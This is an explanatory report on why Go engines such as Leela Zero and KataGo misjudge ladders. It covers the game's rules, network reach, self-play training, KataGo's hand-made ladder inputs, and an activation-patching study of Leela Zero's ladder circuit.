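# Ladders and cyclic groups: two blind spots of superhuman Go networks

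## How a Go engine judges a position

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. For about a decade, computer programs have played it better than any human. The strongest programs, known as Go engines, combine a neural network, which evaluates a position from the current arrangement of stones, with a search through possible continuations. But their networks have misjudged two things that amateurs learn early: the ladder, a long forced chase across the board, and the cyclic group, a group of stones that loops round and joins itself. Both failures result from a few rules of the game and from how engineers build and train the networks.

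### The rules

Black moves first. Once placed, a stone never moves, but the opponent can capture it. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties, so two stones side by side in the open have six between them. Stones that touch only diagonally are separate chains.

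When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy chain, the whole chain comes off the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari. For example, a lone white stone away from the edge with black stones on three sides is in atari, and Black can capture it next turn unless White adds a stone to gain liberties or captures one of the attackers.

Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own chain without liberties, unless the move captures something. This is why eyes matter. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses; a group is one or more chains that live or die together, even if they are not yet solidly joined. Suppose a group has one eye. The opponent can fill every liberty on the outside and then play inside the eye, and that move is legal because it captures. Against two eyes the method fails, since a stone in either eye has no liberties and captures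 nothing while the other eye is open. Here is a black group in the bottom left corner of the board, with X for a black stone and a dot for an empty point:

```
X X X X
. X . X
```

White can surround these six stones completely and still never play on either dot, so the group is alive. Without the black stone between the dots, the group would live only if Black played there first and made two eyes, because a white stone there would leave room for only one. A group that cannot make two eyes against good play is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it belong to separate chains, and the opponent can put one of those chains in atari and force the owner to fill the point. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players race to capture, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

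The ko rule forbids immediately repeating a board position. In the position below, O is a white stone, and Black can play on the dot in the middle row to capture the white stone to its left.

```
. X O .
X O . O
. X O .
```

The new black stone is then in atari. If White could retake immediately, the board would return to its earlier state and the players could repeat the captures forever, so White has to play somewhere else first, preferably with a threat that Black must answer. Longer repetitions are also possible, for instance when three kos are open at once. Many rule sets prevent them with superko, a ban on any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Japanese rules have no such ban, so a game played under them can end without a result.

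The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one for every point they occupy or surround, and White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, typically 7.5. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo, one of the strongest engines, trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are designed for computer play. These rules include no such agreement, so a player has to capture dead stones to get the points.

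Players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. In a two-stone game, Black starts with two stones, usually in opposite corners, and White moves first.

### Policy, value and search

Go players call working out a sequence of moves in the head "reading" (if Black plays here, White must answer there, and so on). They also judge a great deal just from how the stones look, and a Go engine has a counterpart to each of these skills.

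The neural network provides the quick judgement. Its input is a stack of 19×19 grids of numbers; one grid might hold a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 elsewhere. Its two main outputs are the policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and the value, which estimates who will win. The original AlphaGo used separate networks for these. Later engines use one network with two output parts, or "heads", though people still call the heads the "policy network" and "value network".

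Reading is the job of Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, and goes through the same steps many times:

1. Walk down the tree from the current position. At each point a formula picks the next move, weighing the policy's probability for the move, the average value found behind it so far, and the number of times earlier walks have tried it.
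2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Pass the resulting value back up, and update the average of every move on the path.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The first walks will mostly go through A. If the search finds good replies to A, A's average falls and later walks shift towards B. The engine normally plays the move that the search tried most often. The number of positions the engine examines before a move is called the number of visits. With one visit there is no search, and the engine plays the move with the highest policy probability.

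### Learning from self-play

Nobody has a list of correct Go judgements to train such a network on. The engine produces its own training data by playing games against itself, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo does this. For each position the program stores how the search divided its visits among the legal moves, and at the end of the game it stores who won. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce an error of roughly this form:

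L = −c · Σ z log ẑ − Σ π(m) log π̂(m)

The first sum is about the value: z is the actual result of the game and ẑ the network's prediction of it. The second is about the policy: π(m) is the share of the visits that went to move m, and π̂(m) is the probability that the network gave it. The constant c, which KataGo sets at 1.5, balances the two. (A further term, left out here, keeps the weights small.)

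The policy learns to predict the search's choice, and the value learns to predict the game's result. If the policy gives a move 5% but the search spends 60% of its visits on it, because the replies all turn out badly for the opponent, training pushes the 5% towards 60%. The network then rates the move highly in similar positions before any search takes place. The next round of search starts from these better guesses, looks further ahead, and supplies a better training target. But if a kind of position rarely occurs in self-play, or if the search regularly misses the key move there, the data contain little that can correct the network.

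The two outputs also learn from very different amounts of information. A game of 200 moves yields up to 200 policy targets, each covering every legal move, but only one result, which Wu describes as a single noisy win or loss. If Black lost because a group that looked safe was dead, the result alone doesn't show which group it was. KataGo therefore has an additional output that predicts who will own each point of the board at the end. Its target is 1 if the player to move ends up with the point and −1 if the opponent does. The error then falls on the stones that the network predicted would survive but the opponent captured. Wu found that this output and a similar one for the final score made learning much more efficient, though he offers the explanation about groups only as an intuition.

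### The engines

AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, was the program that overtook human professionals. Experts had expected that to take at least another decade until AlphaGo beat a European champion in 2015 (Fortune, 2016). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one (Aju News). AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games. Besides the stones, its input included features designed by programmers, such as the number of liberties of each chain and whether a ladder would work.

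AlphaGo Zero (2017) used neither. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its input was little more than the stones in the last few positions and the colour to move. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. Few others could afford to repeat the work. Wu estimates that the main AlphaZero run used 5,000 of Google's AI chips for a combined total of about 41 chip-years.

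Leela Zero, an open-source project that the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto began in 2017, got its computing power from volunteers, who generated the training games on their own computers. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Neither program used hand-made features beyond the position itself.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, brought some of them back, including a grid that marks stones capturable in a ladder. With this and other changes, it came close to the strength of an earlier Leela Zero network while using, by Wu's estimate, about a fifth of the self-play computation. Wu puts that network at professional level or possibly just above. Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, and that run has produced more than 106 million games, according to the project's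 training site. In August 2026, the project began to move self-play to transformers, a different type of network.

### How far a network reaches

All the engines above started with convolutional networks, which became standard in image recognition. A 3×3 convolution computes a new number for each point on the board, a weighted sum of the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. The weights are the same everywhere on the board. For example, if the input has a 1 at each black stone and a 0 everywhere else, and the weights are 1 for the four adjacent points and 0 for the rest, the result is the number of black stones next to each point. Training finds the weights, and most of them have no such simple meaning.

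A channel is one grid of results. Each layer has many channels, each computed from all the channels in the previous layer. The strongest KataGo network of 2022 had 256 channels per layer.

Deep networks of this kind consist mainly of residual blocks. Each block passes its input x through a few layers to compute a correction F(x), then outputs x + F(x). The results of earlier blocks therefore stay available unless a later block changes them. In Leela Zero, F consists of two 3×3 convolutions, with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero.

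It is easy to work out how far information can travel in such a network. One 3×3 convolution carries it one point in every direction, diagonals included. A second convolution carries it one point further. Each residual block therefore extends the reach by two points. Leela Zero has one more convolution at the entrance, before the first block, so after b blocks the reach is

r = 1 + 2b

and the part of the board that can influence a given point, its receptive field, is a square 4b + 3 points wide, cut off at the board's edges. After four blocks the reach is nine, enough for the centre point to draw on the whole board. Two opposite corners are 18 points apart, and that takes nine blocks. A stone 12 lines away can first make a difference in the sixth block.

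Leela Zero's networks grew over the years. One that Wu used for comparison had 15 blocks, which gives a reach of 31 points, and the last ones had 40. The later blocks in these networks therefore have enough reach to connect two far corners. The early blocks do not, so any calculation that depends on the far stone must happen in the remaining blocks. The formula gives only an upper limit on reach, and a distant stone that can affect a point may still have little or no effect on it after training.

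The count does not apply unchanged to KataGo, because some of its blocks use global pooling. These blocks compute summaries of the whole board, such as the average of a channel, and feed them back to every point. A distant stone can therefore affect a point much earlier. But an average over the board does not preserve the stone's location, and a ladder depends on exactly where the stone is.

### What "superhuman" means

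In this report, an engine is superhuman if it beats the best human players in ordinary games. This describes its average play, so a superhuman engine can still get some positions badly wrong.

Strength also depends on the search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 was much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move, and far beyond them with ten million. The paper is less clear about the same network without search. It calls the network competitive with top professionals in one place and comparable to a top-100 European player, a considerably weaker level, in another. On either description, the network alone is not clearly better than the best humans, and KataGo passes them somewhere between one visit and 4,096.

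The best recent comparison with a human is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026, in which Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game, though some headlines, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, made the match sound like an upset on level terms. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points, and the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game.

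The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) reports that he still lost the first game by resignation. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, largely by avoiding complicated fights and protecting his lead.

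Even so, most people in the Go world had expected Shin to do worse, because KataGo had won its earlier two-stone games against professionals overwhelmingly. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that the best human alive is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo under these time limits. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match from the online school Go Magic, assumes that humans can no longer compete with the top engines without a handicap.

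## Why networks misread ladders, and how input features helped

The ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. Reading one means following a forced sequence to its end, without having to judge shape or balance. But AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, ELF OpenGo never played them reliably, and Leela Zero got into trouble with one against a human. KataGo has had far fewer problems, mainly because a small conventional program reads the ladders on the board and adds the results to the network's input.

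### A ladder, move by move

In a ladder, the attacker gives atari with every move, and the defender has one way to run each time. Here is the lower left corner of a board just before a ladder begins, with X for Black and O for White:

```
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  . X O . . . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

The white stone at C3 has two liberties, C4 and D3, and it is Black's turn.

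| Move | Player | Point | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | C4 | D3 |
| 2 | White | D3 | D4, E3 |
| 3 | Black | E3 | D4 |
| 4 | White | D4 | D5, E4 |
| 5 | Black | D5 | E4 |
| 6 | White | E4 | E5, F4 |
| 7 | Black | F4 | E5 |
| 8 | White | E5 | E6, F5 |

White's chain never has more than two liberties, and Black always takes one of them. After eight moves the corner looks like this:

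```
5  . . . X O . .
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

Move 5 repeats move 1 one point higher and one point further right, so the pattern shifts one step diagonally every four moves.

Black has to give atari from the correct side each time. At move 3, Black could also give atari from D4, but White would then extend to E3 and have three liberties, at E2, E4 and F3. Black can't put a chain with three liberties in atari in one move, so the ladder fails.

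If the rest of the board is empty, the ladder runs into the upper right corner. (The columns are lettered A to T, without an I, so that corner is T19.) White reaches S18 at move 60. Black gives atari at S19, White runs to T18, and Black captures 32 stones by playing T19 at move 63. In general, a ladder that starts n diagonal steps from the corner takes

N = 4n − 1

moves, and here n is 16. A White player who sees this coming doesn't run at all. It is much cheaper to give up the stone at C3 and play elsewhere.

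### How one distant stone decides the result

Now suppose White already has a stone at Q16, a common opening move. The ladder starts the same way, but at move 50 White plays Q15, which connects the fleeing chain to the Q16 stone, known as a ladder breaker, and gives the chain three liberties.

A failed ladder usually ruins the attacker, just as a successful one ruins a defender who runs. Here the chase has left 25 black stones on the board, each a separate chain with only two liberties. White can play C5, for example, and put the stones at C4 and D5 in atari at the same time. Black can save only one of them, and the same weakness recurs all the way up the board.

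A breaker can stand beside White's path as well as on it. White's chain occupies two neighbouring diagonals, and Black's stones occupy one diagonal on each side. A white stone one diagonal further out on either side can also work, because it takes a liberty from one of Black's stones. That makes six diagonals to check, which some players call the "rule of six". In MikeKyle's *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a 2018 discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, John Fairbairn wrote that humans use this rule for most ladders instead of reading them out. A British 4-dan amateur replied that he did not, and wasn't sure what the rule was.

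On the outermost diagonals, moving the distant white stone by one point can change the result, even though the position near C3 stays the same. With the stone at Q13 instead of Q16, White runs to P14 at move 46. This leaves the black stone at P13 with a single liberty, because White occupies the three other points next to it. When Black gives the next atari, White captures P13 instead of running, and escapes. With the distant stone one point lower, at Q12, the stone at P13 has two liberties at the same moment, so White has nothing to capture and the ladder runs on to the corner.

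Other stones can reverse the result again. With White at Q16 and Black at M12, the fleeing chain reaches the black stone first and is captured there. As a rough guide, the nearest stone on the six diagonals decides whether the ladder works, though several stones close together can complicate this. Ahead of C3, these diagonals contain nearly 90 points, about a quarter of the board.

To judge the ladder from the stone at C3, a network needs information from Q12 and Q13, which are 13 columns away. Leela Zero's reach after b residual blocks is r = 1 + 2b, so it needs six blocks to reach that far. Before the sixth block, nothing the network has computed at C3 can depend on whether the white stone is at Q12 or Q13.

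### Ladder mistakes from 2017 to 2019

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes what AlphaGo Zero learned during a three-day run of 4.9 million games. After three hours it chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It understood ladders only much later, which surprised Silver and colleagues because humans learn them early. The paper gives no error rate, so it's hard to know how reliable AlphaGo Zero's ladder play became.

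For ELF OpenGo there is a measurement. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, collected 100 games with ladders from an online server on which an early version of the program had played. From each game they took the position in which the ladder was decisive, and they enlarged the set eightfold with rotations and reflections. They then tested networks from different stages of training on these positions, once with 1,600 rollouts per move and once with 6,400. (A rollout here is one walk down the search tree, roughly the same as a visit.)

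The mistake rate fluctuated considerably during training. It tended to fall while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, stayed the same. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, ladder play got worse before it recovered. The network was still making mistakes late in the full run of 1.5 million training steps and about 20 million self-play games. The larger search generally helped but did not eliminate them.

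The test positions came from games that a ladder had decided, so the mistake rate doesn't show how often the engine lost an ordinary game because of a ladder. Its match against professionals gives some idea. In the 20 games that the early version won, using about 80,000 rollouts per move, its estimate of its own chances sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage this way but could not keep it.

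The evidence about Leela Zero is more anecdotal. In January 2018, Uberdude reported in *Leela Zero Stuck* that it was having trouble with ladders against a human on an online server. He estimated its strength at about 1 dan, give or take a few stones, so it was not yet superhuman. Later that year, a participant in MikeKyle's discussion wrote that it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder through a common corner sequence.

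### Why ladders are hard to learn

In much of Go, a slightly wrong judgement does little harm. A network that overestimates a framework of stones by two points will usually still choose a reasonable move. But a ladder either works or fails, so an intermediate estimate is wrong either way. If a network can't distinguish the position with Q12 from the one with Q13, the best it can do is give White an intermediate chance of survival in both, even though White certainly dies in one and escapes in the other.

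Distance makes this harder, but it can't be the whole explanation. AlphaGo Zero's networks had 19 or 39 residual blocks after the first convolution. By the same formula, they could reach 39 or 79 points, far more than the board requires. The policy output also combines all the points of the board at the very end, but it uses only two numbers per point. These networks had enough layers to connect C3 with any possible breaker, but they still had to learn to use them for this.

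One participant in the forum discussion, moha, suggested that a network might read ladders by finding the closest stone along each diagonal, comparing the distances, and checking which colour comes first. Several layers would have to pass these intermediate results along. Finding the closest stone helps little with ladders until later layers can use the result, so training is unlikely to develop that step first. moha thought this calculation was close to the limit of what ordinary training could discover, though he had heard that AlphaGo Zero learned it.

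David Wu, KataGo's author, also thinks the real difficulty is the distance across empty space. Most tactics depend on stones near each other, so giving little weight to a lone stone on the other side of the board works well for a network in most positions.

Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning that their structure doesn't favour the kind of rule ladders follow, and that they memorise particular situations instead. A Facebook AI (2019) post about the same research suggested that each additional length of ladder probably needs additional training. This is plausible for a convolutional network. Because it applies the same weights everywhere, what it learns about a ladder in one part of the board carries over to another. But a longer ladder needs the signal to pass through more layers, and nothing in the design makes the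 step from 10 points to 12 the same as the step from 8 to 10. The experiment measured the network's mistakes but did not examine how it arrived at them. Later research did find a circuit inside Leela Zero that judges ladders.

Search could in principle make up for this, since a ladder has hardly any branches. Facebook AI argued that tree search is poorly suited to such sequences because it works with probabilities. For example, if each of 63 correct moves has a 95% chance of being picked, the chance of picking all of them is about 4%. That calculation underestimates the search in these engines, which doesn't pick moves at random and keeps returning to moves that have done well. But each walk adds only one position to the tree, so the search needs about 60 walks down the same line to reach the capture, and a wrong evaluation halfway can send the remaining walks somewhere else.

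### Did self-play hide the mistake?

Another possible explanation is that the engines' self-play games contained too few good examples of ladders. Bill Spight suggested this in Uberdude's thread. He argued that if neither side can tell whether a ladder works, neither side plays it out, so the network never learns whether it works, or takes a very long time to learn.

Other players doubted that the engines would leave ladders alone. MikeKyle assumed that a network could recognise the start of a ladder even if it couldn't predict the end. The ladder would then be a coin toss, which an engine should avoid when ahead and favour when behind. moha had similarly argued in the earlier thread that the losing side in self-play has a reason to try an unclear ladder, because its opponent can't read the ladder either. In that case the training games would contain plenty of ladders.

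A player called kwhyte made a third prediction, that the network would first learn that all unclear ladders work. He reasoned that running in a ladder that works is much worse than chasing in one that fails. It is not clear that the first mistake is so much worse, because the attacker in a failed ladder is left with a string of isolated stones, which usually loses the game as well.

According to moha, who was partly passing on what he had heard, the engines behaved in several of these ways. ELF OpenGo learned to avoid ladders because they usually favoured the opponent. Early versions of Leela Zero took the risk of playing them, though how readily they did so swung back and forth for a while, perhaps depending on whether more ladders had won or lost in a network's training. Later versions gave ladder moves enough probability for the search to examine them and reject the ones that failed. This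 worked for ladders at or near the current position but not for those deeper in the search tree.

Spight's explanation fits only an engine that avoids ladders. An engine that plays out bad ladders loses many stones, and the result of the game goes into its training data. If Leela Zero's preference really swung back and forth, its networks were trained on enough ladders to change their evaluations but did not learn a rule that held from one position to the next. The swings in ELF OpenGo's mistake rate suggest the same, since a lack of examples would more likely have kept the rate high.

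Leela Zero's method of selecting networks may have added to the gambling. A new network had to beat the old one in a match spread over many volunteers' computers, and the project stopped the match early if the first results were lopsided. Short games finish first, and games decided by an early ladder are short, so a network that won quickly had an advantage over one that won slowly. This part of moha's account has some independent support. Tian and colleagues warn that if a program starts 1,000 test games and counts only the first 400 to finish, the result favours short games.

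Another participant, chut, went further than Spight and argued that engines would never learn ladders from each other unless their search could read them to the end. He believed that AlphaGo's search must contain a special mechanism for doing so. Someone pointed out in reply that DeepMind's papers describe no such mechanism. AlphaGo Zero did learn ladders through self-play, though slowly, using 1,600 simulations per move, the same number as ELF OpenGo.

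Ladders would also be hard to learn even if both sides read them perfectly, because White would give up the stone at C3 immediately and the long chase would never appear in the training games. The network would train only on the first position, the move the search preferred there, and the result of a game in which some 200 other moves also mattered. Better ladder play therefore makes complete ladders rarer in the data. This might help explain why the engines' ability to read ladders came and went, but that is a guess.

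### Putting the answer into the input

A conventional program can solve most ladders almost instantly, and the original AlphaGo made use of this. Its inputs, listed on a University of Alberta course page, included several kinds of liberty count, as well as "ladder capture" and "ladder escape", which marked the moves that would capture something in a ladder or escape from one. In a test, AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of expert human moves with all its hand-made features and 55.7% with only the board and the move history. These figures don't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs.

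AlphaGo Zero dropped all of these input features and used only 17 grids, which showed the recent positions and the colour to move. DeepMind wanted to show that a program could become superhuman with no knowledge beyond the rules. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed the same design, partly to find out whether others could reproduce the result.

AlphaGo Zero became extremely strong without ladder inputs. Silver and colleagues had it play 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same network architecture but also used hand-made features and was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of them. The two programs differed in too many ways for the match to test the effect of the features, but it shows that an engine can reach the top level without them with enough training.

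KataGo had a much smaller budget, and Wu put the features back. Of the 18 grids in the input that he describes, seven are about liberties and ladders:

| Input | Number of grids |
|---|---|
| Stones whose chain has one, two or three liberties | 3 |
| Stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, now and in each of the last two positions | 3 |
| Moves that catch enemy stones in a ladder | 1 |

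Wu counts any inescapable capture by consecutive ataris as a ladder, even if the chase doesn't run diagonally.

A ladder solver needs only the rules and a way of counting liberties. In outline, it works like this for a chain in atari:

1. Try each of the defender's possible answers: extending from the last liberty, or capturing an attacking chain that is itself in atari.
2. Count the liberties after each answer. With three or more, the chain escapes. With one, the attacker captures it on the next move.
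3. With two liberties, try an atari from each side and return to step 1.

The ladder works if the attacker has a successful continuation against every reply by the defender. In the example from C3, an atari from the wrong side fails at once, because White's next move gives the chain three liberties. The solver therefore follows one long line with very short branches. It examines little more than a hundred positions for a 63-move ladder and doesn't need the neural network.

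With this input, the network no longer has to connect C3 with a stone 13 columns away. The mark is on C3 itself, and it disappears if a white stone stands at Q13 instead of Q12. The network still has to learn what the mark means for the game, but that is a local question with many examples in self-play. The program recalculates the marks for every position the network evaluates, including those reached during the search.

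### What the inputs improved

Wu found that liberty counts and ladder marks solve different problems. Networks have trouble counting the liberties of large, sprawling chains. When he supplied the counts as input, blind spots about liberty shortages disappeared, as far as he could tell, but ladder play did not improve significantly. Before a ladder is played out, its chains are small, and a network can already count their liberties. It needs to account for the distant stones, and a liberty count at C3 gives no information about them.

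Marking the stones that a ladder would capture did help. Wu reported that a network with this input never got common ladders wrong, again as far as he could tell, and that it also judged other tactics better when they depended on a ladder. The marks also saved the tree search from having to solve the same ladder again in each of the dozens or hundreds of variations where it appears. A human avoids this repetition by reading the ladder once and remembering the result until somebody plays a stone that might change it.

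Marking failed ladders in the input makes the engine weaker in some rare positions. Occasionally it is right to chase a stone even though the ladder fails, because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol played a famous game of this kind. With the ladder marked as a failure, the engine searches the chase less and is more likely to miss it. Wu accepted this weakness because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

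His paper measures how much the features contributed to training by comparing KataGo's 19-day main run with a run of about two days that lacked the game-specific inputs and two small rules that shorten the end of the game. After each had used about two days' worth of self-play computation, the full version was rated 1329 Elo and the reduced version 1168. With a gap of 161 points, the stronger side should win about 72% of games. The reduced version needed roughly 1.55 times as much training as the full version to reach the same rating, a substantial effect close to the factor of 1.60 for global pooling.

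The reduced version also lacked the liberty counts, the marks for areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing, and an input related to komi. Wu did not test these separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ladder inputs. It also counts only the work of the neural network and leaves out the time the solver takes. One participant in MikeKyle's discussion had objected that an engine would have to check every atari in its search, and might lose more time than it gained. KataGo did beat ELF OpenGo in two matches with equal or nearly equal thinking time per move, winning 246 of 400 games in one and 254 of 400 in the other. KataGo had many other improvements, but the solver evidently did not slow it down enough to cancel them.

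### Ladders that are not yet on the board

Wang and colleagues, whose list of known weaknesses draws largely on discussions with Wu, describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo. This is fair for ladders already on the board. But in December 2021, in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower posted a position that KataGo still got wrong, from a game between one of its newer networks and Leela Zero. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time recommended a losing move, and still did after more than 500,000 playouts. The move relied on a ladder that would arise several moves later and fail.

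The inputs mark ladders in the current position and the two before it. They don't show ladders that will appear only after the next few moves, so the network has to anticipate those without their help. Once the search reaches such a ladder, the solver can mark it, but a solver that considers only ataris and direct captures may still misread it. Wu looked at the position and concluded that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, which he did not consider exactly a blind spot.

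The C3 example shows how a correct mark can mislead an engine. Suppose there is no white stone at Q12 or Q13, but White can play Q13 and threaten to capture something large on the right side. The solver marks C3 as capturable, which is correct as long as Black is free to continue the ladder. White plays Q13, Black answers the threat, and White now has a ladder breaker. The mark on C3 then disappears, two moves too late for an engine whose evaluation relied on the capture.

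Neither sunshower nor Wu blamed the input feature for the mistake. The last network from KataGo's previous training run also had ladder inputs and handled the same ladder without difficulty, so something about the newer network's training must have contributed. This led sunshower to ask whether further training can introduce new blind spots, but one position isn't enough evidence to tell. Wu said he would see whether the position could serve as a training example.

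Published tests have not kept up with the engines since then. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a purely convolutional network struggled to recognise ladders and that adding transformer blocks helped. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, still cites ELF OpenGo as its example of an engine that mishandles ladders. No comparable test seems to have appeared for the KataGo networks trained in 2025 and 2026.

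## What happens inside Leela Zero when it judges a ladder

Leela Zero's input doesn't mark ladders, so the network or the search has to judge them from the stones alone. By 2020, one of its largest networks could distinguish a working ladder from a broken one without search, at least in a simple test. In 2023, Haoxing Du examined a network of the same size and traced most of a ladder breaker's influence to a single channel in the first five residual blocks.

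### Seven networks and one ladder

In March 2020, xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven Leela Zero networks on a position where White can put a black stone at F4 in atari by playing G4. There were two versions. In one, the ladder works and G4 is the only good move. In the other, Black has stones at Q16 and R17 that break the ladder, so G4 is a mistake. These are the probabilities that each network gave G4 before any search:

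| Network | Residual blocks | Ladder works | Ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The first six networks rated G4 about the same in both versions, and only the 40-block network rated it differently. Distance explains part of this. Q16 is 12 lines from G4, so a network needs six residual blocks to connect the two points, and two of the first six networks had only five. But the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had more than enough to connect them and still missed the breaker. The 40-block network also came much later in the project, so it isn't clear whether its size or the further training made the difference.

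Search did not correct the middle-sized networks' mistake. xela gave each network 2,000 visits on the broken ladder, and those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks each used more than 1,850 of them on the losing move. In the 10-block network's search, Black's escape at F5 had an initial probability of only 6% and received 34 visits. The search followed the ladder part of the way across the board and stopped at a position that the network rated 79% in White's favour. The five- and six-block networks all settled on a different move, but the oldest of them chose C3 in both versions of the ladder, so its correct answer was probably luck.

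Between the two versions, xela changed the stones in the other corners as well as the breaker, so the 40-block network might have learned only that black stones in the upper right are bad for this kind of ladder. Uberdude suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it stopped working, to see how sharply the network reacted. xela liked the idea, but the thread ends without a result.

Another participant, ez4u, found a case that a slightly later network got wrong. White gives atari at G4, and Black replies far away at P15, which is in the ladder's path and breaks it. The network recommended Q14 for White, a move that leaves the ladder broken. After 1.3 million visits, its search had tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, the network's estimate of White's winning chances began to fall within 2,000 visits. So even the late networks could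 miss a simple breaker one or two moves ahead.

### Du's network and boards

Du was an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the study on the forum LessWrong as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, participants in a Redwood research programme, contributed to the ladder experiments.

Training teaches the policy to predict the outcome of a search, and Du wanted to know whether the network does this by running some kind of internal search. Ladders looked like a good place to start because the rule is simple. The attacker should continue unless there is a breaker. DeepMind has not released its Go networks, so the strongest candidates were KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo was probably stronger, but its input already marks ladders, so studying how it judges them would mostly have shown how it uses those marks.

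Leela Zero's only change to AlphaGo Zero's design is an 18th input grid, which corrects a slight bias in favour of Black. Du used the largest version, which has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million weights. That is a little over a third the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early language model that researchers had already studied with similar methods. Du never ran the tree search, so all the results concern the network's policy alone.

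The data consisted of 50 pairs of boards. Each board shows a ladder that has already started, with Black attacking and about to move. One board in each pair also contains the simplest kind of ladder breaker, a single white stone in the ladder's path. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary from pair to pair, as does the ladder's starting length. For each board, Du measured the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move that continues the ladder.

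Without a breaker, the average log probability of the ladder move was −0.925 (39.7%). With a breaker, it was −3.375 (3.4%), so the breaker made the move about 12 times less likely. These percentages are slightly different from ordinary averages of the probabilities because Du averaged the logarithms. The network clearly responds to breakers, but the averages don't measure how often it chose the correct move or how much the 50 pairs differed.

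Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. The result for longer ladders is surprising, since more of the sequence is already on the board. Du attributes it to players almost never playing ladders out, which makes long ones very rare in the training games. This fits the suspicion that good ladder play removes complete ladders from the data. Because the study covers only ladders that Leela Zero handles well, the mechanism it describes might not work, or might not exist, for the others.

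### How patching works

An activation is one of the numbers that a network computes for a particular position. The weights stay the same from one position to the next, and the activations change. Looking at activations can show that some of them change when a breaker appears, but many will change without affecting the move. Activation patching tests whether they matter by copying activations from one board to another:

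1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the matching board without the breaker and record the log probability of the ladder move.
3. Run it on the second board again, but replace some activations with those saved from the first board. For example, replace the 361 numbers that one channel holds after one block.
4. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and record the new log probability of the ladder move.

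If the probability stays near 39.7%, the replaced activations had little to do with the breaker. If it drops towards 3.4%, they carried the information that there was one, since no breaker was on the board. Du expressed the result as a share of the full difference:

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

All three terms are log probabilities. Suppose a patch lowers the average from −0.925 to −2.15. The effect is

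(−2.15 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925) = −1.225 / −2.45 = 50%

An effect of 50% corresponds to a log probability of −2.15, or a probability of 11.6%. This is more than halfway from 39.7% to 3.4% because the scale is logarithmic. A patch that makes the ladder move more likely has a negative effect, so the positive effects alone could add up to more than 100%, as one reader pointed out in the comments.

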